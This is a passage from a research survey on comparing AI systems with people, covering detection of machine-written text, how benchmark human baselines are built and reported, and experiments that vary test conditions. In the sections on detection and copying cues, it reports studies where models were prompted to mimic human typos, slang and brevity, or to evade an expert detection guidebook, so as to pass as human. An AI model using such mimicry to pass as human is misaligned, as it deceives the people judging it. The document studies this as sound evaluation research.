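Russell and colleagues had only five experts, but they used one expert's success to predict who else would succeed and were right about all four others, which makes the result more convincing than it would usually be with such a small sample. They can't show how much of the skill comes from using language models and how much from working with text for a living.

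The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25% and originality in 24%. Non-experts also paid attention to vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy word, whereas the experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The experts noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" while models switch to "notes" and "explains". One expert looked out for invented names, which was a useful cue because 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained an Emily or a Sarah.

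Even experts can rely on the wrong cue. One of the five experts treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This expert detected 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer model that wrote more informally. The errors did not change the majority vote because the other four experts were still right.

### Does experience help?

The studies seem to disagree about whether experience with AI helps people identify machines. Russell's experts were nearly perfect, and in Li's speech test the listeners most familiar with AI did clearly better than the least familiar. But Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from using chatbots often or knowing about language models.

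This is partly because these studies measured different kinds of experience. Russell's non-experts, who included people who used language models for things other than writing, did no better than chance. A survey question about chatbot use puts someone who asks for recipes every day in the same group as a professional who edits AI drafts, even though the first person may never have studied a chatbot's prose.

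Experience with AI also seems to help people recognise machines more than it helps them recognise humans. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 33 AI experts were better than others at recognising machine responses but not significantly better at recognising human ones. In Zhao's study, frequent chatbot users were better at finding GPT-5's answer because they gave more weight to punctuation and typos and had stopped relying on length. They had no advantage when asked to find the person's answer, which is what interrogators in a three-party test have to do.

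The material matters too. Russell's experts had whole articles, mostly in a model's normal style. Jones and Bergen's interrogators typically saw about four short replies from each witness, and the persona prompt asked for most replies to be under five words. That leaves little room for a "testament" or an Emily. In speech, every second contains information about the voice, which may be why familiarity helped Li's listeners even with short clips. (Younger listeners also did better, so familiarity may not be the whole reason.)

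Finally, Jones and Bergen could easily have missed a real effect. Each interrogator gave only four verdicts, so luck strongly affected individual scores. Suppose that people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that its correlation with experience is 0.5. The correlation with their *measured* accuracy would be only about 0.2, and it would be significant in both groups in less than half of studies of this size.

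The most plausible reading is that close experience with machine writing helps people a lot in identifying long texts in a model's usual style, but much less with a few short messages written in a persona. Giving Jones and Bergen's public transcripts to experts like those in Russell's study would test this directly.

So far, short training hasn't been shown to substitute for extensive experience reading machine writing. Feedback didn't help participants in Jakesch's study, and in Zhang's it led to only a small, statistically non-significant improvement. Russell's experts received no feedback during the study, but they had already read a great deal of machine writing.

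### When models copy the cues

A cue is useful because it is more common in one source than in the other. For a judge who sees a cue such as a typo,

$$\frac{P(\text{human}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{machine}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{P(\text{human})}{P(\text{machine})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{human})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{machine})}.$$

If typos appear in 40% of people's messages and 5% of a machine's, a typo multiplies the odds of a human author by 8. If the machine's developer tells it to make typos in 40% of its messages, that factor falls to 1 and a typo is no longer evidence either way. At 60%, a typo makes a machine author more likely, and a judge who still treats typos as a sign of a human will be wrong more often than one who ignores them.

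In their persona prompt, Jones and Bergen had the model imitate many human cues at once. They told it to leave out apostrophes and the full stop at the end of a sentence, use some slang, and keep most replies very short. They also told it to ask questions back, but not in every reply, which protects it against interrogators who suspect a witness that always does.

Garcia and colleagues tested copying more directly by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to be shorter and contain typos. Participants' accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance. The rewritten answers had about as many typos as people's, but participants still took a typo as a sign of a person. First-person wording remained a useful cue because the researchers hadn't tried to change it.

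Readers who use more cues are harder to fool. Russell and colleagues paid their experts to list the cues they used, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it. The expert who relied on informality caught none of these articles. The other four caught between 87% and 100%, though one of them also mislabeled 23% of the human articles as machine-written. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 42% of their correct explanations, down from 57%, but they found new cues. For instance, the model now quoted real people instead of invented ones, but gave them titles like "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than journalists do.

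Machines can also overdo the habits they copy. The machine in the Personal Imitation Game had learned that its target used emojis and "let's gooooo", but not how often or when. Friends complained that it overused the emojis and said "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation.

### Recognisable style in blind ratings

Evaluators often compare AI work with human work by asking people to rate both without telling them which is which. This works only if the style doesn't reveal the source, or if raters don't care what the source is.

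Garcia's participants were more likely to agree with answers they believed came from a person, regardless of who had written them. Yet in the most difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with people's, apparently believing that people had written the model's answers.

Prejudice may not fully explain the lower agreement, because the researchers didn't control who participants believed had written each answer. Someone who dislikes an answer may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. Researchers could separate the two effects by labeling answers "human" or "AI" at random and checking whether the label changes agreement.

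If a belief that AI wrote something does lower its rating, the effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. Suppose that raters deduct $b$ points from work they think is by AI, and that they judge a share $p_H$ of the human work and $p_M$ of the machine work to be human. The machine then loses

$$b\,(p_H-p_M)$$

points relative to people. With a 10-point deduction and raters who are right 70% of the time about both sources, this comes to 10 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 4 points. If raters can't tell the sources apart, the deduction falls equally on both and the comparison is fair.

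Style can also bias ratings in the machine's favour, even when nobody suspects AI. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had US adults compare moral explanations by people and by GPT-4. According to the published version, participants rated ten pairs, assuming that people had written everything. They rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When they then had to identify the computer's explanations, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's seemed better.

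*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the preference to style and notes that university undergraduates wrote the human explanations. People may therefore have preferred GPT-4's polished prose to hurried student prose, which would be weak evidence about whose moral reasoning is better. Garcia's results give this some support, because the preference for AI answers in the most difficult dilemmas disappeared with the shorter, less polished versions. But the preference had been clear only for the newer model, and the rewritten answers came from the older one, so the change of model may be partly responsible. Length and typos also didn't predict agreement with individual answers.

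Researchers can reduce these biases by matching the two sets of work for length and format, and can check for any that remain by asking raters at the end to guess the source of each item. If the guesses are no better than chance, beliefs about the source can't have favoured either side by much. If they are better than chance, the ratings need more careful interpretation, because raters may have recognised the machine's work by its style or by its quality. Rewriting everything in one style would hide more clues, but it could also remove real differences in clarity that the ratings should measure.

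## How human scores on benchmarks are produced and reported

Most comparisons between people and AI use benchmark scores rather than a judge. Researchers have produced even the best-known human scores in very different ways, although readers tend to treat the human score as a fixed property of the test, like the number of questions.

### Crowd workers and committees

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang et al., 2016) introduced a reading test with one of the most quoted human scores. Crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted the answers. At least two more workers then answered each test question for $9 an hour, at a suggested pace of 24 seconds per question. The researchers calculated the human score by marking one worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers.

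The score therefore measures how well workers agree with one another. If two workers are asked where water droplets collide with ice crystals, one might highlight "within a cloud" and the other "a cloud". Scored against the first, the second answer gets 0% on exact match but 67% on F1, which gives partial credit for shared words and ignores articles. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, so many of their exact-match errors were only disagreements about where an answer begins or ends. They also had one fewer reference answer to match than models did, because their own answer was removed from the key.

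For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer, which scored 89.5% on F1. They note that the human score for SQuAD 1.1, 91.2%, was probably too low because it came from a single worker. "Human performance" therefore means one worker's answers on SQuAD 1.1 but the majority answer of about five workers on SQuAD 2.0. *FQuAD* (2020), a French test modelled on SQuAD, avoids an arbitrary choice of worker by using each of three human answers in turn as the prediction and averaging the scores.

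According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), models passed the human score on the first SQuAD test in September 2018 and on the second in March 2019. The report also describes the human baseline as people answering multiple-choice questions, although SQuAD has no answer choices.

SuperGLUE, a set of English language tests, has an average human score of 89.8. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers. For the others, they used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Workers first practised on up to 30 questions and could check their answers. Only those who did at least as well as the median worker could continue. Five of them then answered each question, usually in a sample of 100 per task, and the majority answer counted as the human one. A majority vote among five of the better workers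 should score higher than a typical worker would alone.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how researchers had produced each of these scores. The table gives some of its findings, along with the highest score among the five leading systems at the time.

| Task | Who answered | Test questions answered | How answers were combined | Human score | Best system, 2023 |
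|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two contexts? | 4 annotators | 300 of 1,400 | average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC: reading comprehension | 4 native speakers | all | majority vote | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE: does one text imply another? | 5 workers per question | 500 of 3,000 | majority vote | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 5 workers per question | 100 of 3,245 | majority vote | 89.0 | 92.4 |
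| COPA: causes and effects | 5 workers per question | 100 of 500 | majority vote | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The systems answered every question, while people usually answered a small sample. On BoolQ, the five-worker vote got 89 of 100 questions right, which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 81% and 94%, so the best system's 92.4% doesn't show that it was better. On COPA, people got everything right, so no system could have beaten them.

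The choice of tasks also affected the human lead. Wang and colleagues left several candidate tasks out of SuperGLUE because BERT, a Google language model from 2018, beat their human baseline or came close to it. On a paraphrase test, for example, BERT scored 91.9% and people scored 84%. Wang and colleagues call these baselines conservative and note that they depend on how clear the instructions were and how engaged the workers were. On the tasks that remained, people led the best BERT system by nearly 20 points on average when SuperGLUE appeared.

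### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual competition, programs assigned photographs to 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories per photograph, and its answer counted as an error if none of them was right. The human error rate usually cited, 5.1%, comes from a single person.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how this annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. The screen showed all 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures each. GoogLeNet, that year's winning program, got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of this person's errors came from overlooking the correct category in the list, so the test partly measured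 how well someone had learned the list.

The researchers also estimated the error rate of an "optimistic" human by counting a photograph as correct if either annotator labelled it correctly. On the 204 photographs that both labelled, this gave 2.4%. The estimate is generous because two people with five guesses each could name up to ten categories.

When machines overtook people depends on which of these figures is used. GoogLeNet already had a much lower error rate than the second annotator in 2014. The winning programs beat the first annotator in 2015, with an error rate of 3.57%, but did not beat the optimistic figure for the pair until 2017, with 2.25%.

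*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) made the first published claim to have surpassed people on this test, with an error rate of 4.94%. That is 0.16 points lower than the first annotator's error rate but within its 95% interval of about 4.1% to 6.3%, so the claim was premature even for this one person. The later winning scores fall below the interval and support the claim for this annotator. The paper adds that its result doesn't show that machines are better than people at recognising objects in general.

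Later descriptions of the baseline leave out most of this. A web page that Karpathy built to help measure human accuracy attributes the 5.1% to "our best annotators", in the plural. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human" and does not mention the sample or the second annotator.

### Expert scores that are estimates or borrowed

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports MMLU scores of 34.5% for workers from Mechanical Turk and about 89.8% for experts.

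The first is a measurement, though the paper doesn't give the number of workers. If the workers guessed among the four options whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew only about 13% of the answers, since 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25 ≈ 0.345. Some may have known more but not bothered to think, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

The second figure, 89.8%, is an estimate, since no group of experts took the test. Where questions came from a real exam, Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile, which was around 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made what they call "an educated guess". This method is far too imprecise to justify the decimal place. No single person is likely to reach 89.8%, because it combines the results of top candidates in different fields, such as medicine and law. When the test appeared,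 the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which was above the crowd workers and less than half of the expert estimate. Leading models now score above 90%.

GPQA tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. To measure expert scores, its developers recruited specialists who had a PhD or were studying for one. Two specialists in the relevant field tried each question, as did three people with similar training in other fields, who could search the web. Across the full collection of 546 questions, the specialists were right about 65% of the time and the people from other fields about 34%. People often cite these scores for a different set of questions from the one on which they were measured.

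Most model scores, however, are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The developers selected it mainly by keeping questions that both specialists had answered correctly and most of the non-specialists had got wrong. The original answers can't provide a fair baseline for this subset, because the selection raises the specialists' score and lowers the non-specialists' score. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* nevertheless gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on these 198 questions. *GPQA*, a page in a UK government collection of AI tests, gives 69.7% for experts and attributes it to the original paper. OpenAI published the same figure in 2024, after recruiting its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions.

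The difference between the two expert baselines can determine whether a weaker result counts as better than experts. The UK page reports that GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% in a two-minute run in December 2025, which is just above one baseline and clearly below the other. The best models score above both. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45%, with two other models above 94%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

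### Three meanings of "human" on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Human scores have ranged from about 60% to 100%, depending on the puzzles and on how the human score is defined.

In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 crowd workers on the first version of ARC, with up to three attempts per puzzle. The workers solved an average of 76% of the 400 training puzzles and 64% of the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. Commentators sometimes compared the 76% with models' scores on the evaluation puzzles, which overstated human performance on those puzzles by about 12 points. At least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles (98.8%), so the same data could support a human score of 64%, 76% or 99%.

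The second version, from 2025, used the last kind of definition. The developers tested more than 400 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. They then gave the human panel's score as 100%, although the average participant scored 60%. The 100% follows from the rule for including puzzles, so the panel could not have scored anything else. A panel would have come close even without this selection. If each person has a 60% chance of solving a puzzle and ten people try it independently, the probability that at least two succeed is

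$$1-0.4^{10}-10\times0.6\times0.4^{9}\approx 0.998.$$

In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on this version. This was well above the average participant's score and well below the panel's, so the model could accurately be described as either superhuman or subhuman, depending on which human baseline was used.

The number of attempts matters for machine scores too. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a semi-private set of puzzles from the first version, far above the crowd workers' 64%. It generated 1,024 candidate solutions for each puzzle and chose among them. The crowd workers' figure is an average over individuals who had three attempts, on a different set of puzzles. The o3 score is suitable for judging what the model can achieve regardless of how much computation it uses. Comparing o3 with people at similar effort would require either a score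 for o3 with a few attempts or a human score that pools many people's answers.

### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

A percentile compares a score with a population, so choosing the wrong population can make a correct score misleading. The clearest example is from March 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers, and that this put it around the 90th percentile of test-takers.

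Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), found that the 90th percentile reported for GPT-4 roughly matched data from February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Most law graduates take the exam in July. Many February test-takers have already failed in July, and they score much lower than test-takers in general. Martínez calculated the same score's percentile in other groups.

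| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | GPT-4's percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last drop is easy to reproduce. Suppose a score is at percentile $q$ in a group, a fraction $f$ of the group fails, and the score itself is a pass. Once the people who failed are left out, its percentile becomes

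$$q'=\frac{q-f}{1-f}.$$

With $q=0.62$ and 27% failing, the result is 0.48. The same answers place GPT-4 above most first-time candidates but slightly below the typical candidate who passed.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. GPT-4 scored high enough to pass in every state that used the exam, which can be shown without a percentile. For the claim that GPT-4 did better than most people leaving law school, first-time candidates are a reasonable comparison, and the claim is true on the whole exam but false on the essays. For a claim about lawyers, the people who passed are the closest of these groups, though practising lawyers who hadn't revised for years might do worse than those who had just passed.

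Martínez also questioned the score itself. He replicated GPT-4's multiple-choice result but found problems with the essay grading. The essay percentiles are therefore the least certain numbers in the table, even though writing essays is probably the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work.

### What audits of human baselines found

By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to 8th place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 30th on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard. Declerck and colleagues attributed this partly to flaws in the baselines. They found small samples and inconsistent scoring, and details about the annotators were often missing from papers. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour when it was disclosed. They suggest that low pay may explain why people did badly on some tasks. This is plausible but untested, because no one had given the same questions to well-paid and badly paid workers.

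They concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance by language models, but said their audit couldn't show that people were still better. Their criticism of these baselines still applies, but their conclusion about models is dated because it concerned systems from 2023 and earlier. They also recommended that researchers publish each person's answers, which would be particularly useful because anyone could then recalculate the baseline as an average, a majority vote or a best score.

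Tests that combine images and text have similar gaps. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced such benchmarks. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't give the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution, though both can strongly affect scores when the answer depends on a small detail in a large picture. Kang and colleagues also tested people under controlled conditions, and on one benchmark these participants scored 38 points below the published human score.

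Of the 47 papers that stated a human accuracy, 40 put it above 70%. Kang and colleagues stress that missing details don't show that the original studies were careless. The researchers may have chosen sensible conditions but not described them. Without those details, though, readers can't tell whether the people a model beat had ten seconds or ten minutes to answer.

AI companies' safety reports have the same problem, and the stakes are higher because a company may use a comparison with experts to judge whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for details of any human baseline. If there is none, it calls for developers to explain why one was unsuitable or impractical and to offer another point of comparison.

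*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually graded each test independently. The group then settled disagreements and sent its assessments to the companies for comment. All three reports included a version of a virology troubleshooting test, but only the reports on o3 and Opus 4 gave human scores for it. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models.

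When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original report omitted expert scores, so readers could see that the model had improved on its predecessors, but not that it had reached the level of specialists.

The added scores also show why the differences between the two tests should be reported. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one, which is much easier. The model o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 44% and 35% respectively on the harder one. Gemini's virology score therefore can't be compared directly with the experts' score, even though a chart can easily show the two side by side.

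The reports are from 2025, and companies may have changed their practice since. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report at the time was probably worse.

### Baselines meant to show that a task is solvable

Many of these baselines had a modest purpose. In defence of the scores they couldn't reproduce, Kang and colleagues say that the original researchers only wanted to show that people could do the tasks. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang collected human answers to confirm that their data were clean. If people agree with the answer key on most questions, most questions are clear enough to answer and most of the key is probably right.

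When a human baseline is meant to show that people can do a task, some apparent faults in the method are sensible choices. Taking a majority vote filters out careless mistakes that would make a question look harder than it is. Counting a puzzle as solved if anyone on a panel solves it is better than averaging their scores, because one correct solver shows that it can be solved. Even a small, badly paid sample can be enough, since if bored workers get 90% right, attentive people could do at least as well.

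A solvability baseline supports the claim that a model has room to improve. In 2018, the best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66% on their new questions, 23 points below the human score. If the workers who produced the human score weren't trying very hard, the true gap was larger, which would strengthen the claim.

A model that beats inattentive workers may still be worse than attentive ones, so beating a low baseline can't support a claim of superhuman ability. If the baseline is set at the top of the human range, a model that beats it on a fair test has a strong claim, but one that falls short may still be better than nearly everyone. Readers should therefore consider whether a human score is likely to be too low or too high before using it.

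The defence doesn't apply to everyone who publishes such scores. SuperGLUE's leaderboard ranks the human baseline among the competing systems, which encourages readers to see a contest, and the full title of *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* includes "Surpassing Human-Level Performance". Researchers who want only to show that a task is solvable could make that clear next to the number, for instance by labelling it "majority of five workers on 100 questions" instead of "human".

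Passing a solvability baseline can still be a good reason to look for a harder test. In July 2019, the best system on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, was 1.3 points above the human score of 87.1. Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE no longer left enough room to measure progress, not that machines understood English better than people, and built SuperGLUE to replace it.

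## Experiments that change the conditions under which people are tested

A published human score comes from one set of conditions, and readers can't tell from it how people would have scored under others. Researchers can find out by keeping the questions the same, changing what people see, know or may do, and checking whether the conclusion about the machine changes. The claim that a machine beats people is fairly safe if its lead remains after every reasonable change. But if the lead disappears when people get longer to look at a picture, researchers have to report the viewing time as part of the claim.

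### Four ways of looking at a picture

After their audit of benchmark papers, Kang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They reduced 960 questions about pictures, 96 from each of ten benchmarks, to two possible answers each. The picture appeared either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for an eye movement, or for as long as the participant wanted. Participants read the question either only after seeing the picture or both before and after. Every question appeared in all four conditions, though nobody answered the same question twice, so differences between the conditions can't be due to some having easier questions.

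In all, 153 people completed 35,136 trials. Of these people, 100 took the main test online, 20 took it in person and 33 took a follow-up test with different answer options. The table gives the online participants' accuracy and the number of models, out of 20, that did better. (Kang and colleagues report the first and last counts, and the other two follow from the models' scores.)

| Picture | Question | Human accuracy | Models above people |
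|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | after | 66.9% | 13 |
| 80 ms | before and after | 68.7% | 13 |
| unlimited | after | 75.8% | 7 |
| unlimited | before and after | 81.0% | 6 |

Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people had time to search the picture, but 1.8 points when they only glimpsed it. On the RealWorldQA benchmark, the gap between the first and last conditions was 24 points.

Seven models scored between 68% and 76%, close to the human scores, so whether they count as better or worse than people depends on the viewing conditions. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people by at least 12 points in all four conditions.

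Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition as the standard, because models also receive the question with the picture and have no 80-millisecond limit. This seems right for most claims about models, since "better than people" normally means better than people who were able to look at the picture properly.

### Answer options and screen size

The follow-up test restored the original answer options, usually about four, to 192 of the questions. Human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, depending on the viewing condition, mostly because people were less likely to guess correctly with more options. In the easiest condition, people scored 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original ones. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 47% of the answers with two options and 44% with the original ones.

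Some models' accuracy fell by much more than the loss of lucky guesses would explain. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, fell from 81.7% with two options to 51.3% with the original options, or from 8 points above people to more than 6 points below them. Eight models beat people on these questions with two options, and six did with the original options. With only 192 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance, but Qwen's drop is too large for that. Apparently the wrong answers that Kang and colleagues had removed were often the ones it chose.

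Three of the ten benchmarks came with a published human score. For Winoground, it was 89.5%, close to the 87.5% that people achieved in the best condition of the new experiment. Kang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the other two, which were well above their own results for MMVP (95.7% against 82.5%) and V\* (98.95% against 60.6%). The comparison isn't exact, because they used only a sample of each benchmark. But the original scoring was stricter for both, since MMVP required correct answers to both questions in a pair and V\* often had more than two options. These differences should have made the published scores lower than the new ones.

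The screen is a more likely explanation for V\*, which asks about small details in large pictures. Participants saw pictures at most 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom in. On eighteen questions, at least half of the people in the best condition answered incorrectly while all eleven of the strongest models answered correctly. Nine of those questions came from V\*. Enlarging the pictures from 2.5 to 6.7 inches raised overall accuracy by only 2.7 points, which would make sense if some details were too small to see at either size. Only a test that lets people zoom would settle this. Until then, a model that scores above the 60.6% may be outperforming people who couldn't see the answer.

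Reducing the visual detail a model receives can also change whether it outperforms people. When Kang and colleagues cut the visual detail given to Qwen2.5-7B from 1,280 units to 16, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%, which took it from above to below the accuracy of people in the best condition.

### Training that only people received

People often get preparation that models don't. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute about grammar in which this difference changed the result. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects when one clause sits inside another. In the made-up sentence "The dogs that the man near the cats owns bark", for example, "owns" has to agree with "man" and "bark" with "dogs", although "cats" is closer to both verbs.

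The people in that study received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received no examples. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Lampinen's result removes the original evidence that the models lacked the grammar. It is weaker evidence that the models handle the grammar better than people do, because nobody knows how many examples in a prompt are equivalent to one training session, and the people never saw the most deeply nested sentences. Testing untrained people on the same sentences would show how much of the trained people's score came from the training.

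Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) got a similar result in vision research. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, they adapted an earlier object recognition experiment to make conditions more equal, and the original difference between humans and machines disappeared.

### Tasks that hide ability

Even with equal preparation, the way a question is asked can hide what a model knows. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the idea of a "task demand" from research on children. A task demand is an incidental obstacle, such as having to understand the instructions.

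One study tested 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on more and less demanding versions of the same tasks. For grammar, the more demanding version asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, while the other checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. For reasoning, the more demanding version required the model to write an answer, while the other required it only to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on a list. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting answer.

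The less demanding versions generally produced higher scores, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The effect of model size on the gap was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and analogies, but not for puzzles like the one about the coat. The gap also shrank over the course of training in one model that Hu and Frank followed. A demanding test can therefore make a small model appear to lack an ability it has, and exaggerate a larger model's advantage.

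Probabilities are harder to use in fair comparisons with people, because researchers can't measure them directly in a person. Hu and Frank mention reaction times as a rough equivalent. If researchers score a model on its probabilities but require people to understand instructions and press the right key, the people face an extra demand. Probabilities are useful for finding out whether a model has knowledge that its answers may not show, but a comparison of scores should require models and people to answer in the same way.

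All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none had been further trained to follow instructions. The gap shrank with size and training, so these particular demands probably matter much less for today's leading models. They can still matter for models without such further training. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a model that can't answer in the format required by a false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another person is mistaken. The model's probabilities may still reveal this ability.

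### Equal scores, different mistakes

Changing the conditions can also bring people's scores down to a machine's level without making them fail on the same questions. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 24 people pictures of objects, some upright and some rotated, and asked them to choose between two names for each. With unlimited time, people chose the right name for 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best of five image-recognition networks scored 70.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a more general model, scored 97.7%. When people saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to about the image-recognition networks' level, but they made different mistakes.

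Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network had failed on them, which was somewhat unfair to the networks. On the other rotated pictures, people were almost perfect and the best network scored 82%, so the selection doesn't explain the whole difference.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a way to measure whether two systems fail on the same items, which they call error consistency. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

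$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if their mistakes are unrelated. If a person and a machine see the same 100 pictures and each gets 80 right, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa depends on how many pictures both get wrong.

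| Pictures that both get wrong | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.375 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

An accuracy table would show 80% for both the person and the machine in every row. But in the first row the person could never correct the machine, while in the last row at least one of them is right about each picture. This difference matters when one system is used to check another. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a second run of GPT-6.1 caught only 4 of 23 mistakes the model had made when clicking on items on a screen, whereas a different model caught 14.

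In early work on vision, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.33 between two people, but only about 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain. The two networks evidently found the same pictures difficult, and these were mostly not the ones that people found difficult.

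But kappa depends on accuracy. Suppose a person gets 5 pictures out of 100 wrong, and a machine gets the same 5 and another 25 wrong. They agree on 75%, the expected agreement is again 68%, and kappa is only 0.22, even though the machine made every mistake the person did. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn that many comparisons of people with networks have this problem, while two people usually have similar accuracies. Part of the low agreement between people and machines may therefore come from unequal scores.

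It is also a noisy measure. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 trials, the uncertainty in a single kappa can be about as large as the difference between people and machines that researchers were trying to measure. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, so that there are enough mistakes to compare. They also reanalysed data from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, an experiment with 90 people and 85,120 trials. It had found that the best models exceeded people's accuracy on most sets of distorted pictures but still made different mistakes from people. The gap between people and machines remained after the reanalysis, but many differences between models did not. The overall ranking of models by how human their mistakes are was fairly stable, but a model's exact place in it is not very reliable.

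More recent studies found similar results. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer vision models. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distorted pictures by how difficult people found them, because a distortion that people handle easily can't be compared fairly with one that makes them fail. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently similar to people, but no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another.

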